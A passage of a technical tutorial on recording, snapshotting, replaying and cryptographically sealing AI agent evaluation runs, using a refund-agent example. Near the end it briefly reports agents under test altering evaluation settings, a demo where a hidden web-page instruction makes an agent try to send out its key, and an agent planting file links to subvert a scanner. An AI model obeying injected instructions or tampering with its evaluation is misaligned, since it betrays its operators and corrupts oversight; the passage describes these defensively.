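| 1 | Left-ready enters the state and triggers the observer | Right-ready enters the state |
| 2 | The observer finds no right-ready and writes 0 | Left-ready enters the state and triggers the observer |
| 3 | Right-ready enters the state | The observer finds right-ready and writes 1 |

The final states differ because the observer reads something that another piece of code produces. In the refund example, "left" could be the order lookup and "right" a fraud check, while the observer could be the code that decides whether to pay as soon as the order record arrives. To rule out such cases, a runtime would need information about what each piece of code reads, writes and emits, and what triggers it. Nakajima leaves a general rule to future work.

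A recorded order establishes what happened in one run. If the journal lists left-ready before right-ready, everyone who rebuilds the state from it gets 0. *Repair or Resample?* therefore requires the recorder to capture scheduling decisions as well as outside results. But the recorded order doesn't show whether the opposite order was possible, or whether it would have led to the same state. A rerun, or the continuation of a fork, may produce the signals in the opposite order.

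A fixed running order can also hide this dependence. ActiveGraph processes events in the order they arrive and runs the matching code in the order programmers registered it. Nakajima's test software therefore reverses the order of the events, the order of the matching code, or both.

Two programs may also try to write to one journal at once. In Stately's storage, each writer specifies the position where it expects to add its entry. If another writer has already taken that position, the second write fails, so the two can't interleave unnoticed. The journal's entries are in the order the storage accepted them, which may differ from the order in which the outside services acted.

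### A journal of the complete state

In *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied simulated worlds in which several agents act at the same time. In one test, six agents proposed moves on a grid, and the researchers processed the proposals in all 720 possible orders. When the software carried out the moves one by one, agents competing for the same space ended up in four different arrangements, depending on the order. When it collected all the proposals and resolved them together under fixed priorities, the order of arrival did not affect their positions.

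Removing the effect of order can make a simulation less useful. Under one policy, the software rejected all agents that wanted the same space, and only 31% of agents got through a doorway in time. When the software used random tickets to decide who went first, 90% got through in time.

The system's journal begins with the initial state of the simulation and records changes to the complete state, including positions, queues, unfinished actions, memories and relationships between agents. At the start of each time step, the software adds an entry before unfinished actions advance, so that the journal includes their effects, and then adds the changes it committed. Replay applies these changes without calling a model or deciding again which moves succeed. It also checks sequence numbers, digests of the state before and after each step, and a chain of digests that links the entries.

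In twelve scripted runs, replay reproduced all 156 saved checkpoints. It also rejected all 1,332 journals that the researchers had damaged by deleting, duplicating, swapping, changing or cutting off entries. Replay could detect a missing ending only with a separate copy of the final record. Without that copy, it accepted all 144 journals that stopped early at the end of a complete time step.

Despite its name, the complete-state journal leaves out the fixed parts of the world and its configuration, separate text logs, and the state of the model and the random-number generator. It can rebuild what happened, but an experimenter who wants to continue a run from the middle must get the missing parts elsewhere. Because replay applies recorded results, it can't show whether the original rules were right. If the software wrongly let two agents through the doorway, the replay will let them through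 again.

### Removing secrets without breaking replay

A journal copies everything that crosses a boundary, which can include passwords, access keys and customers' addresses. The recorder has to remove them before it writes the entry, since nobody may change the entry afterwards. Chronicle does this and keeps the structure of the data, so that tests can still find the fields they need.

NovaFabric searches its files for known patterns before it writes the manifest, then scans the cleaned files again and saves the result. Seyedkazemi Ardebili lists passwords, database connection strings, several types of access token and personal data in general among what the scanner doesn't recognise. A second scan that finds nothing therefore doesn't prove that a file is safe to publish.

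Redaction can also make a replay fail. Suppose the order lookup returns a payment token, which the program must send with the refund. If the recorder replaces the token with "removed" in entry 5 but with something else in entry 8, the replayed request won't match the journal. Using the same placeholder everywhere solves this, unless the program checks the token's length or format. The placeholder will also fail if a fork sends it to a live payment service.

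Keeping only a digest of the secret doesn't help, because a digest can be used to check a value but not to reproduce it. It may not protect the secret either. If the secret is a four-digit code, anyone with the digest can find it by hashing all 10,000 possibilities. NovaFabric keeps only digests of some tool results at its lower recording levels, but it stores the full text of model calls at every level because replay needs the responses.

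Checkpoints can contain the same secrets as the journal, and only one of Inspect's two methods for saving sandbox files encrypts them. The simplest protection in an evaluation is to give the agent invented customers and test payment tokens, which the journal can keep in full. The experimenter's access keys for the model provider still need redacting, but replay doesn't need them because it doesn't contact the provider.

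## Saving the environment and the rules of the test

A second agent can continue the refund run from just after the order lookup only if the experimenter saved a state snapshot and a contract snapshot as well as the journal.

### What a state snapshot must hold

| Part of the state | In the refund run | If the snapshot omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The shop's returns policy, the agent's notes | The agent reads a later version or finds nothing |
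| Databases | Order 1182, not yet refunded | A second agent may find the refund already paid |
| Process memory | The conversation, variables and cached records | The program restarts and loses its place |
| Open sessions | The login to the payment service | The next call fails, or the agent logs in again |
| Clock | Two days after delivery | The return period may have ended |
| Random streams | The position of each random-number generator | Random tool failures hit different calls |

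The files and process memory in a snapshot have to come from the same moment. Restoring only the files leaves the running process with contents in memory that no longer exist on disk, and restoring only the process leaves it working on files that have since changed. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox for agents that saves and restores the two together. The sandbox takes each snapshot between the agent's actions and makes it available only once it has both parts.

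A database restore can fail unnoticed. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved database files back into AppWorld, the software kept using copies in memory and reported no error. A digest of the restored state revealed the problem. After they reset the copies in memory, all 25 restorations, five for each of five tasks, matched the saved state.

Open sessions are hard to save because half of each connection is on another machine. DeltaBox keeps its connections to the model provider in a separate process outside the snapshot, and the restored agent communicates with that process. Restoring a process also doesn't turn back the machine's clock, so the program has to read a saved time instead.

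The order database may also run on a server that the experimenter can't freeze. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that sends database commands through a proxy. In a single transaction, the proxy saves the affected rows, makes the change and records which rows it touched. To return to an earlier state, it undoes the changes in reverse order. It rejects any command it can't undo, and it relies on nobody else changing the same data. This method allows rollback but not forking, because two branches would share one live database. Planarian therefore disconnects a forked sandbox from the database unless the database can create branches itself.

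### Four ways to return to a saved state

*Prefix re-execution* starts a fresh environment and repeats the recorded actions up to the chosen point. It needs little storage, but it takes longer as the run grows, and it works only if every action has the same effect the second time. A *container image* saves the files but not what the programs held in memory, so the experimenter has to restart the programs. A *virtual-machine checkpoint* saves the memory and disk of a whole simulated computer, including its operating system.

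*Copy-on-write* leaves the saved data untouched and stores only later changes, so many branches can share one base. This suits agents because each step changes little. In the coding runs that Dong and colleagues analysed, an average step altered 12.2% of process memory and about 0.005% of the file data. To save files, DeltaBox freezes the current layer of changes and puts an empty one on top. To save a process, it keeps a paused duplicate that it can duplicate again.

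Dong and colleagues timed several of these methods on software-repair tasks in which an agent tried different branches and backtracked. Each search saved its state about 26 times and restored it about 28 times. The container figures are a general range, and the others are averages from those searches.

| Method | What it restores | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix re-execution with a file copy | Files, and process state if every action repeats exactly | 0.31 s, once per search | 14.2 s |
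| Container image and restart | Files | 0.05–10 s | 1–10 s |
| Virtual machine: CubeSandbox | Files, processes, operating system | 0.84 s | 0.64 s |
| Virtual machine: E2B | Files, processes, operating system | 1.07 s | 0.42 s |
| Copy-on-write: DeltaBox | Task files and the agent's processes | 0.011 s | 0.002 s |

Copying files took 4% of the 14.2 seconds. Repeating the actions took 51%, and restarting the agent and reloading its indexes took the rest. Saving and restoring used 41.5% of the total running time with E2B and 46.3% with CubeSandbox, compared with 1–2% for DeltaBox, which saves its state while the agent waits for the model.

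DeltaBox's speed has drawbacks. The paused duplicates take up memory, and memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 snapshots when the researchers set no limit. DeltaBox can instead discard old duplicates and restore from disk in about 9 milliseconds. Its snapshots also leave out the operating system's kernel and any files outside the task's own directory, so if an agent changes a setting elsewhere on the machine, the change will affect every branch.

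Planarian combines copy-on-write files with process checkpoints that save only changed memory. Guo and colleagues took a snapshot after every tool call and replayed recorded runs to measure the delay. On nine system-administration tasks, Planarian added 1% to the completion time, while full snapshots added 20%. On 16 build and configuration tasks, Planarian added under 3% and full snapshots added 59%. On 50 database tasks, snapshots and rollbacks of both the sandbox and the remote database added 3%. With 8 gigabytes of data, Planarian saved memory 74 times faster and files 231 times faster than full snapshots did. It restored memory only four times faster because it still had to rebuild a large process.

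These savings matter most in searches and training runs that restore states thousands of times. An experimenter who forks one evaluation at one point can wait 14 seconds, and should care more about whether the restored state is correct.

Taking snapshots can also disturb the run. Guo and colleagues had an agent play video games without snapshots, and again with a snapshot taken after every step but never used. The agent scored higher with the snapshots. The pauses to take them may have changed the timing of the game's frames, although chance could also explain the difference. Taking snapshots on the same schedule in both conditions is the safest way to compare them.

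### Identical snapshots that continued differently

Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether a restored state leads to the same continuation as the original. They used AgentCE-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent calls tools to fill hidden slots in a grid, and wrote their own software to save and restore its state. A script that knew the right answers, rather than a model, chose every action. They could also make tools fail at random, and the script then tried again, up to ten times per slot.

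The researchers first turned off the random failures and restored each state five times. In 144 tests covering 108 distinct states, the five copies always had identical digests. The test also caught all 45 small changes they deliberately made to saved states.

The main experiment used 24 states, one for each combination of six subject areas, two numbers of hidden slots (5 and 21), and two points in the run (one third and two thirds of the way through). Tools failed in 5% of calls in one condition and 20% in the other. The five copies of each state still had identical digests, but their continuations now differed in 17 of the 24 states at the lower failure rate and 22 at the higher. The program drew every failure from a single stream of random numbers, and the snapshot didn't record the run's position in that stream.

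The usual remedy is to set a random seed, which makes a generator produce the same numbers each time. Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated the experiment with one seed per state. The table shows how many of the 24 states differed in each comparison.

| Comparison | 5% failures | 20% failures |
|---|---|---|
| Live run and a fresh run with the same seed | 0 | 0 |
| Live run and a state rebuilt by prefix re-execution | 0 | 0 |
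| Live run and a restored snapshot, with the seed set again | 9 | 20 |
| Five restored snapshots with one another | 0 | 0 |
| Live run and a restored snapshot, with the stream's position restored | 0 | 0 |

Each restored copy restarted the random number stream from the seed, so the copies matched one another but not the live run. Suppose a seed produces the numbers 0.61, 0.83, 0.12 and 0.47, and a tool fails whenever its number is below 0.20. The live run uses the first two numbers before the snapshot, so its next call gets 0.12 and fails. In all five restored copies, that call gets 0.61 and succeeds. Prefix re-execution avoided this error because it used the same numbers as the live run before reaching the saved state.

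The restored runs differed from the live run about as often as unrelated runs would. If tools fail with probability $p$, two independent sequences of $n$ calls have the same pattern of successes and failures with probability

$$\left(p^2 + (1-p)^2\right)^n.$$

Over seven calls, unrelated failure sequences match about 50% of the time at a 5% failure rate and 7% of the time at a 20% rate. Using the actual lengths of the continuations, Pakhomov and Nijkamp estimated that unrelated sequences would differ in 45% of states at the lower rate and 84% at the higher rate. The restored runs differed in 38% and 83%, respectively. A short test can mislead because, with only two calls and a 5% failure rate, unrelated sequences match 82% of the time.

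The final grade was the same in every comparison because the script kept retrying until it succeeded. Anyone who checked only the grade would have concluded that the snapshots worked perfectly. A language model might change its plan after a tool fails, so the same error could affect its score, but this experiment didn't test that. The researchers added the one-seed-per-state condition after seeing results from a version that used a single seed for everything. In that version, 18 and 24 states differed, but the 24 states shared only four distinct live runs.

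This snapshot saved only selected fields, but a snapshot of the whole process would normally include the position of its random number generator. Even then, the same fault could arise if the random failures came from a tool server outside the snapshot.

### Checking a snapshot against a live run

Comparing restored copies with one another can't detect an error that they all share. The check needs at least one continuation that didn't come from the snapshot:

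1. Save the state during a live run, let the run continue under a fixed script, and record every call, result and final state.
2. Restore the snapshot in a new process and continue with the same script.
3. Compare the two continuations step by step, as well as by their final grades.
4. Repeat this for many states, and count any that fail to restore.
5. Alter a few snapshots on purpose to confirm that the comparison detects the changes.

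If the live run can't continue, a state rebuilt by re-executing the prefix can serve as the reference, but its starting point needs checking too. TRACE, a published set of paired AppWorld continuations, rebuilt states at 590 points this way. Its developers confirmed that both members of each pair had the same digest of the task and the recorded code. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that this digest covers the instructions for reaching a state, not the resulting state, so it would be the same even if the instructions had led to two different states.

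The result of the check is a replay certificate. For $N$ states, with $\tau_i$ standing for the recorded continuation from state $i$, the agreement rate is

$$\hat{a} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\tau_i^{\text{restored}} = \tau_i^{\text{live}}\right].$$

In the seeded experiment it was 15 out of 24 (63%) at the lower failure rate and 4 out of 24 (17%) at the higher. Restoring the stream's position raised both to 100%. Even with a perfect score on 24 states, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 14% if the states were a random sample. A certificate also applies only to the actions that the script took, so a model that calls a tool the script never used may reach a part of the state that nobody has checked.

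Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish two kinds of certificate. A *pathwise* certificate shows that the restored run takes the same steps as the live run when both receive the same random numbers. An experimenter needs this to make a claim from a single pair of continuations, for instance that an old note about a clearance sale made the agent refuse one particular refund it would otherwise have granted. It may be impossible to get with a hosted model, which can give different answers to identical requests.

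A *distributional* certificate shows that many continuations from the restored state and many from the original give similar results on a named measure, within a margin chosen in advance. This is enough to support a claim about rates, such as the claim that the note makes refusals more common. A snapshot that omits the stream's position fails the pathwise test but might pass this one, because tools still fail 5% of the time.

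Distributional certificates need a lot of data, because failing to find a difference doesn't prove that two states are equivalent. When planning a related experiment, Pakhomov and Nijkamp calculated that the equivalent of 400 to 550 independent pairs of runs could detect a difference of 8 to 10 percentage points in success rate. Showing that two conditions were within 5 points of each other would take about 1,500.

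### What a contract snapshot must hold

For the refund task, a contract snapshot would contain:

- the full prompts, and the template that assembles them
- each tool's name, description and argument format, and the version of the code that interprets the model's requests
- permissions, such as the 100-dollar refund limit
- budgets for turns, tokens, time and retries, and the rule for stopping
- the grader's code and reference answers, and the model and prompt of any language-model judge
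- any simulated customer, and any event planned for later in the run
- operating conditions, such as how many runs share the same servers

*An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (Zhong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) divides this information among three records. A task manifest identifies the task, its starting environment, the reset procedure and the grader. A driver contract describes whatever chooses the actions, including the model, prompt template, parser, budget and seed. A freeze record ties each reported run to the exact versions of all these parts and to its operating conditions. The suite excludes a run from its published results if the manifest, driver details, final outcome or version information is missing. It admitted 930 of 2,114 recorded rows.

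The freeze record has no separate entries for tool descriptions or permissions. The Run Manifest in *Testing Agentic Service Systems* covers both, with a tool profile and versioned records of what the agent may do on someone's behalf. It also fixes events that the agent must not learn about in advance, such as a flight cancellation 30 minutes into a travel task. So far the manifest is a specification with worked examples, and nobody has used it to measure agents.

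Many evaluations use a language model to play the customer, and this simulated user belongs in the contract. The Run Manifest records its model, prompt, memory, random seed and tools, and any human data the developers used to calibrate it. An overly cooperative customer can make an agent look reliable, and an overly literal one can make it look weak. If the customer and the agent use related models, they may also share knowledge and habits that real customers lack.

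*Testing Agentic Service Systems* proposes a test for this problem: keep everything else fixed and run the evaluation with at least two different simulated users. Let $\Delta m_P$ be the tested agent's lead over a baseline on measure $m$ with simulated user $P$. The experimenter must report the dependence if

$$\operatorname{sign}(\Delta m_{P_1}) \neq \operatorname{sign}(\Delta m_{P_2}).$$

An agent might resolve more refund requests than the baseline with a patient simulated customer but fewer with a hurried one. That reversal could be due to chance, so it calls for more runs. Even if the results with both simulated customers agreed, that wouldn't show that either behaves like a real customer.

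### How the rules change a score

Suppose the refund agent makes ten attempts. In six, it looks up the order by number and refunds the kettle. In two, it searches by customer, notices the wrong item, searches again by order number and refunds the kettle. In the last two, it searches by customer and refunds the mug. The table shows what could happen if the experimenter changed one rule and kept the agent the same.

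| Rule changed | Effect | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None: ten tool calls allowed, and the grader checks the refund | Eight correct refunds | 8/10 |
| Budget: only two tool calls allowed | The two runs that search again stop before paying | 6/10 |
| Grader: the closing message must also state the amount | Three of the eight correct runs leave it out | 5/10 |
| Tool description: "Use the order number if the customer gives one" | All ten runs find the kettle at once | 10/10 |

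The saved runs are enough to work out the score under the new grader. They are also enough for the smaller budget, as long as the agent didn't know its limit and so couldn't plan around it. The new tool description changes what the model reads, so measuring its effect requires reruns.

Operating conditions can reverse a ranking. Zhong and colleagues compared two methods of managing web-agent runs. The first discarded invalid or outdated results, and the second adjusted the number of parallel runs when a queue formed at the grader. They measured the reward each method accumulated over time. Under clean conditions, the first method scored 0.052 and the second 0.045. Under a heavier live load, the first fell to 0.035 while the second stayed at 0.045. The order reversed in all 12 combinations of serving software, seed and budget tested, though the study covered only nine tasks.

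A faulty grader can be harder to notice than a changed one. Zhong and colleagues tested theirs with two controls for each of five programming tasks, a reference solution that should pass and an empty change that should fail. These controls failed at first because the software hadn't added the official tests before applying each solution. Once this was fixed, all five reference solutions passed and all five empty changes failed. It makes sense to run such controls whenever the grader or its surrounding code changes, and to save the results with the contract.

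### Three replay classes

How much of a run someone can reproduce depends on what the benchmark saves, so Zhong and colleagues assign each family of tasks a replay class. The classes describe the saved material and don't rank the tasks by difficulty.

*R0* covers short browser tasks, for which the suite saves summary statistics and measurement settings. Another group can check whether new runs give similar figures, but can't reconstruct an individual run. *R1* covers longer web tasks, for which the suite saves the sequence of events, the browser settings and a fixed version of the grader. This is enough to play back a run and grade it again. Playback averaged about 6 milliseconds, compared with 7 seconds for a live run. *R2* covers programming tasks, for which the suite saves the code repository or a snapshot, the manifest and the grader.

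For the refund run, an R1 record would let a colleague confirm that the agent paid 40 dollars for the kettle. If a second agent then requested the customer's other orders, the record would not contain them, because the first agent never requested them. Forking the run requires R2 material, including a working copy of the order database.

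## Fixing the record with hashes, signatures and manifests

An experimenter can save everything a colleague needs to fork the refund run, but the files may change before the colleague receives them. Someone might export the journal again, correct a typing error or remove an embarrassing entry. Digests and signatures reveal such changes. They are much weaker evidence that the original record was accurate or that the experimenter published every run.

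### Turning a record into a digest

A hash function, written $H$ below, turns an input of any length into a digest. SHA-256 returns 32 bytes, whether the input is one word or a 50-gigabyte snapshot. Changing "40 dollars" to "41 dollars" in the input gives a digest that looks unrelated. Finding a *collision*, a pair of different inputs with the same digest, should also be impractical. Otherwise, an experimenter could construct two journals with the same digest, publish the digest, and decide later which journal to show.

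Researchers have broken two older hash functions, MD5 and SHA-1, but SHA-256 is still sound. *Free State Words, Claws and Lists* (2026) presents a theoretical collision attack on a version of SHA-256 cut from 64 steps to 39, and researchers have produced actual collisions only for versions with up to 36 steps. Future attacks may reach more steps, so a record should name the hash function it uses.

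A digest depends on every byte, including bytes that carry no meaning. These two lines of JSON, a common text format for data, describe the same refund but have different digests:

```
{"order": 1182, "amount": 40.0}
{"amount":40,"order":1182}
```

A *canonical serialisation* gives each piece of data exactly one written form. *RFC 8785* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman) sets out rules for JSON. Software that follows them removes the spaces between elements, writes each number in one fixed way, sorts the field names and encodes the result as UTF-8 bytes. Both lines above then become the second line. Lists keep their order, so swapping two tool calls still changes the digest.

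JSON software often stores numbers with limited precision, so it reads the order numbers 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 as the same value, and the two orders would share a digest. Rundgren and colleagues recommend storing numbers this long as text. Their rules leave text unchanged, so two ways of writing the same date still produce different digests. Hashing the stored bytes is simpler for a file that nobody will rewrite, such as a database snapshot.

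### Chaining the entries

The digests in the refund journal each cover a single entry. If someone deletes an entry along with its digest, all the others still match. A *hash chain* links the entries by feeding each digest into the next:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i).$$

Here $e_i$ is the canonical form of entry $i$, and $\|$ joins two pieces of data end to end. The starting value $h_0$ can be the digest of the contract snapshot, which ties the journal to the rules of the test. The table shows the chain for a shortened journal with one entry per crossing and invented digests.

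| Entry | Content | Original chain | Entry 3 edited to 15 dollars | Entry 5 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model requests order 1182 | 5b1f | 5b1f | 5b1f |
| 2 | Database returns the kettle, 40 dollars | c07a | c07a | c07a |
| 3 | Model requests a refund of 40 dollars | 91e4 | **2d88** | 91e4 |
| 4 | Payment service confirms | 3fa6 | **b513** | 3fa6 |
| 5 | Closing message | e82c | **07d9** | none |

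In a five-entry hash chain, editing entry 3 changes digests 3 to 5. Deleting entry 5 changes none of the remaining digests, so the shortened chain passes every internal check. A colleague can detect the deletion only by comparing the chain's last digest, 3fa6, with a separately stored copy of the original final digest, e82c. Comparing against that copy also reveals an edit to entry 3 when someone has recalculated the rest of the chain.

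Chen and colleagues, whose replay accepted journals with missing endings unless it had a separate copy of the final record, also tested this kind of rewriting. They changed metadata in 12 cases and recalculated the digests. All 12 altered journals passed the internal checks but failed when the researchers compared them with the originals' final records.

*Pollard* uses a chain that covers each step's place in the run as well as its content:

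$$z_i = H\big(d \,\|\, C(i, I_i, p_i, k_i, D_i, z_{i-1})\big).$$

$C$ is a canonical serialisation, $I_i$ identifies the step, $p_i$ is its parent step, $k_i$ is its type, and $D_i$ is the digest of its result. The fixed label $d$ distinguishes these digests from those the software computes for other purposes. In tests, the system detected all 1,470 changes to the meaning of a record and raised no alarms over 120 permitted edits to metadata outside the chain. To detect the deletion or replacement of a whole store, it needed digests from outside that store. The software can therefore write final digests to a separate database, which helps only if the person who can alter the store can't also alter the database.

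### Proving one entry with a Merkle tree

A hash chain is a clumsy way to prove a single entry, because the colleague has to recalculate every digest from that entry to the end. A *Merkle tree* makes this cheaper. It hashes the entries' digests in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until only one digest remains, the *root*. For four entries with digests $L_1$ to $L_4$,

$$\text{root} = H\big(H(L_1 \,\|\, L_2) \,\|\, H(L_3 \,\|\, L_4)\big).$$

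To prove that entry 3 belongs to the tree, the experimenter supplies the entry, $L_4$ and $H(L_1 \,\|\, L_2)$. The colleague calculates $L_3$ from the entry, combines it with the other two digests and compares the result with the root. Doubling the number of entries adds one digest to the proof. With 1,024 entries, or $2^{10}$, a proof needs 10 digests, or 320 bytes with SHA-256. In a benchmark of *hark*, an open-source recorder for AI agents, a proof of one event took 14 digests, or 448 bytes. An auditor can check one refund this way without reading the rest of the customer's conversation.

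Small design choices can weaken a tree. NovaFabric's older logs repeated the last digest when the number of digests was odd, so a log of the entries a, b, c had the same root as a log of a, b, c, c. Seyedkazemi Ardebili changed new logs so that the root also depends on the number of entries. In a separate tree for files, earlier versions hashed the contents but not the file names, so someone could rename a file without changing the root.

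### Signatures, timestamps and public logs

A digest doesn't identify the person who computed it. To add a signature, the experimenter creates a pair of keys, signs the digest with the private key and gives out the public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes. Anyone checking the signature still needs a reliable way to learn whose key it is.

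The signature algorithm also has to stay secure for as long as people rely on the record. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the affected algorithms, but said the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. NovaFabric's local signatures use ECDSA P-256 and hark's use Ed25519, neither of which is post-quantum. For an evaluation that others may check years from now, it makes sense to add a post-quantum signature and record the algorithms used.

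*Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), also known as RFC 3161, describes how to get a *trusted timestamp* from an outside authority. The experimenter sends a digest of the journal, and the authority returns a signed token containing that digest and the time. The authority never sees the journal, and the token does not identify the requester. The token shows that the data existed by that time, but an experimenter could get tokens for five versions of a journal and show only one.

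A signed and timestamped record still offers little protection against the operator who runs the evaluation. The documentation for *hark* explains that an operator can discard a run, rewrite its events, sign the new version and present it as the only run. Someone outside the operator's control has to hold evidence of the original to rule out later substitutions.

A *transparency log* can do this. It is a public, append-only list that uses a Merkle tree. *RFC 9162* specifies such logs for the certificates that identify websites. The log's operator can prove that today's list contains all of yesterday's, and anyone can keep a copy and look for suspicious entries. If someone holds a signed timestamp from the log and the operator can't later prove that the log contains the matching entry, that is evidence that the log malfunctioned or the operator cheated. hark can submit a run's signed root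 to a public log run by Sigstore, a project for signing software. If a record has no such entry, hark's verification report labels it "integrity only".

| Mechanism | What a successful check shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Digest | The file matches a digest that the checker already had | Who made the file and whether its contents are true |
| Hash chain | The entries and their order lead to a known final digest | A missing ending or a complete rewrite, if nobody kept the final digest elsewhere |
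| Merkle proof | One entry belongs to the set with this root | Whether this is the right root, and what the other entries contain |
| Signature | A holder of the private key signed these bytes | Who that is, and whether they also signed another version |
| Trusted timestamp | The data existed by the stated time | When the run took place, and whether other versions exist |
| Transparency log | This digest was public by a certain time, and its removal would be detectable | Runs that the operator never submitted |

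### A manifest for the refund run

The manifest collects the digests so that one signature can cover the whole run. The model below uses the earlier twelve-entry journal, with invented values.

| Field | Value | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Manifest version 1, SHA-256, RFC 8785 | Others need the same rules to recalculate the digests |
| Run | r7, no parent run | A fork would give its parent's final digest and the fork point |
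| Registration | Plan 6fd2, run 7 of 10 | Links the run to a plan published beforehand |
| Task | Refund 1182, version 3, digest 88b0 | Developers correct tasks after publication |
| Model | Provider, requested name, name returned by the provider | The provider may substitute another version |
| Model settings | Temperature 0.7, limit of 2,000 output tokens, as sent | The program may not send what the experimenter requested |
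| Agent's program | Code commit, digest of the installed packages | A library update can change the prompts |
| Contract snapshot | Digest 71ac | Fixes the rules of the test |
| Starting state | Digest 3c5e, version of the snapshot software, positions of random streams | Allows others to restore and fork the run |
| Journal | 12 entries, final chain digest b94d | Exposes edits and missing endings |
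| Recorder | Version, capture points, 0 entries dropped | Shows what the recorder could have missed |
| Redactions | Two access keys replaced, version of the rules | Explains placeholders in the journal |
| Final state | Digest d207 | Lets others apply the grader again |
| Ending and score | Finished normally, pass, grader digest 5fe1 | Separates failures from crashes and exhausted budgets |
| Outside records | Digest of the payment service's ledger entry | Supports the claim that the payment took place |
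| Times | Start, end and duration of each call | Useful for debugging, but outside the content digest |

The manifest can't contain its own digest, because adding the digest would change the file. The signature and the timestamp token therefore go in a separate file. The manifest can identify an open-weight model by a digest of its weights, but it can identify a hosted model only by name, and the provider may change the model behind that name.

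A record should say explicitly when a field is empty. If it leaves out "0 entries dropped", a reader can't tell whether nothing was dropped or the recorder never counted. *Deterministic LLM replay (hermetic by default)*, the documentation for Bernstein, a program that coordinates AI agents, applies this to changes made by model providers. Providers sometimes condense a long conversation on their own servers, so the model reads something different from what the agent sent. Bernstein adds a journal entry for each such change it can observe, and records whether it could observe them at all, so that a reader doesn't mistake a lack of entries for a lack of changes.

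The times are outside the content digest because a faithful replay happens at a different time from the original. If the chain covered the clock readings, two runs with identical requests and results would have different final digests. Bernstein therefore computes

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\ \text{event type},\ \text{payload digest},\ i)$$

and leaves the time of day and the elapsed time out of the payload digest, although both remain in the journal. A recording and an exact replay then reach the same final digest, and the first event that differs changes every digest from that point on. Run identifiers that change with each execution need the same treatment.

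Anyone can alter a field outside the digest without detection. The experimenter can make such changes detectable by signing two digests, one of the content for comparison with replays and one of the complete files, including times. The content digest must also cover any clock reading that affects the agent's behaviour, such as the date the refund program uses to check the return period.

### How NovaFabric seals a run

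NovaFabric, in the version that Seyedkazemi Ardebili described in October 2026, saves each run as a folder of ordinary files. If the user asks for a seal, the software fixes the folder's contents in this order:

1. Once the agent has stopped, it removes any links and other special files from the folder and records each removal as tampering.
2. It redacts the secrets it recognises and scans the result again.
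3. It writes a digest of every evidence file into the manifest, including the file that counts dropped events.
4. It signs the manifest, gets a trusted timestamp if the user has set one up, and adds an entry to an append-only Merkle log.

NovaFabric removes links to guard against an attack by the agent, which can write to the folder during the run. A link is a small file that points to another file. Before version 0.107, an agent could plant a link that caused the secret scanner to rewrite a file elsewhere on the machine. Now a folder that contained a link fails verification. NovaFabric still doesn't detect *hard links*, which look like ordinary files.

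Verification reports the signature, the timestamp and the log separately, and distinguishes an intact proof from a trusted one. If the experimenter signs the refund run with a key they made themselves and gets the time from a timestamp authority they run themselves, both will pass the mathematical checks, but a colleague will have no reason to believe the name or the time. NovaFabric labels such a signer "self-asserted" and such a timestamp "unanchored", and its strict mode rejects both. The package that NovaFabric exports for auditors includes the public key for checking its signatures. An attacker could replace the contents and the key together, so the auditor has to get the expected key separately from the package.

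The Merkle log is less independent than hark's because by default it is a database that the operator keeps. An inclusion proof that arrives with the run shows only that the proof is internally consistent, since no outside party has signed or witnessed the log's root. Checking the whole log means recalculating its root from every stored digest, which takes one to two seconds per million entries. Seyedkazemi Ardebili withdrew the promised target of less than 0.2 seconds, which no release had met, because a faster method would give a weaker guarantee.

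A signature protects only the bytes it covers. A signer can mark a run as "authored", "reviewed" or "approved". The signature now covers this label, but in earlier versions it didn't, so anyone could change "reviewed" to "approved" without invalidating the signature.

Agents under test altered evaluation settings in July 2026, so the recorder and its keys must be out of the agent's reach. *hark* runs the agent in a restricted part of the system where its only network connection goes through a separate recorder process. The agent can't write to the log and never receives the real access keys. In *hark*'s demonstration, a web page contains a hidden instruction to send the agent's key to an outside address, and the agent obeys. The recorder blocks and logs the attempt, and the key is only a placeholder. Signing keys need the same separation, because an agent that could use them could sign a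 false record.

### Publishing digests of private data

Experimenters often can't publish a full journal because it contains licensed prompts or customer data. *Pollard* instead publishes digests of such files, using a *digest ledger* to link its summary results to the private files. An auditor who is later given access can confirm that the files are the original ones and recalculate the results. The software also won't produce a summary if a run has no recorded ending, if someone substituted an unapproved model, or if a source file no longer matches its digest. A reader without access can't check the results, but has some assurance that the developers can't quietly replace the underlying data.

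Test developers can use digests in a similar way. They often keep test items secret so that nobody can train a model on them, but readers may suspect that they changed the items after seeing the scores. A *commitment* addresses this. Before the test, the developer publishes

$$c = H(r \,\|\, m),$$

where $m$ is the secret item and $r$ is a *salt*, a long random value that also stays secret. After the test, the developer reveals $r$ and $m$, and anyone can recalculate $c$. To switch to a different item, the developer would need a collision. A trusted timestamp can show that the commitment existed before the test.

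The salt protects short secrets, such as a four-digit code, which anyone could otherwise find by hashing every possibility. A random 32-byte salt has $2^{256}$ possible values, far too many to try. Each item needs its own salt. Otherwise two items with the same answer would have the same digest, and revealing the salt for one item would expose the others to guessing.

A developer with 1,024 items can put the commitments in a Merkle tree and publish only the root. The developer can then reveal one item by providing it with its salt and a 320-byte proof, while the other 1,023 stay secret. But a commitment can't hide the items from the provider of a hosted model, which receives them during the test. It also doesn't stop developers from committing to several sets of items and revealing only whichever set suits them best.

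### What sealing cannot fix

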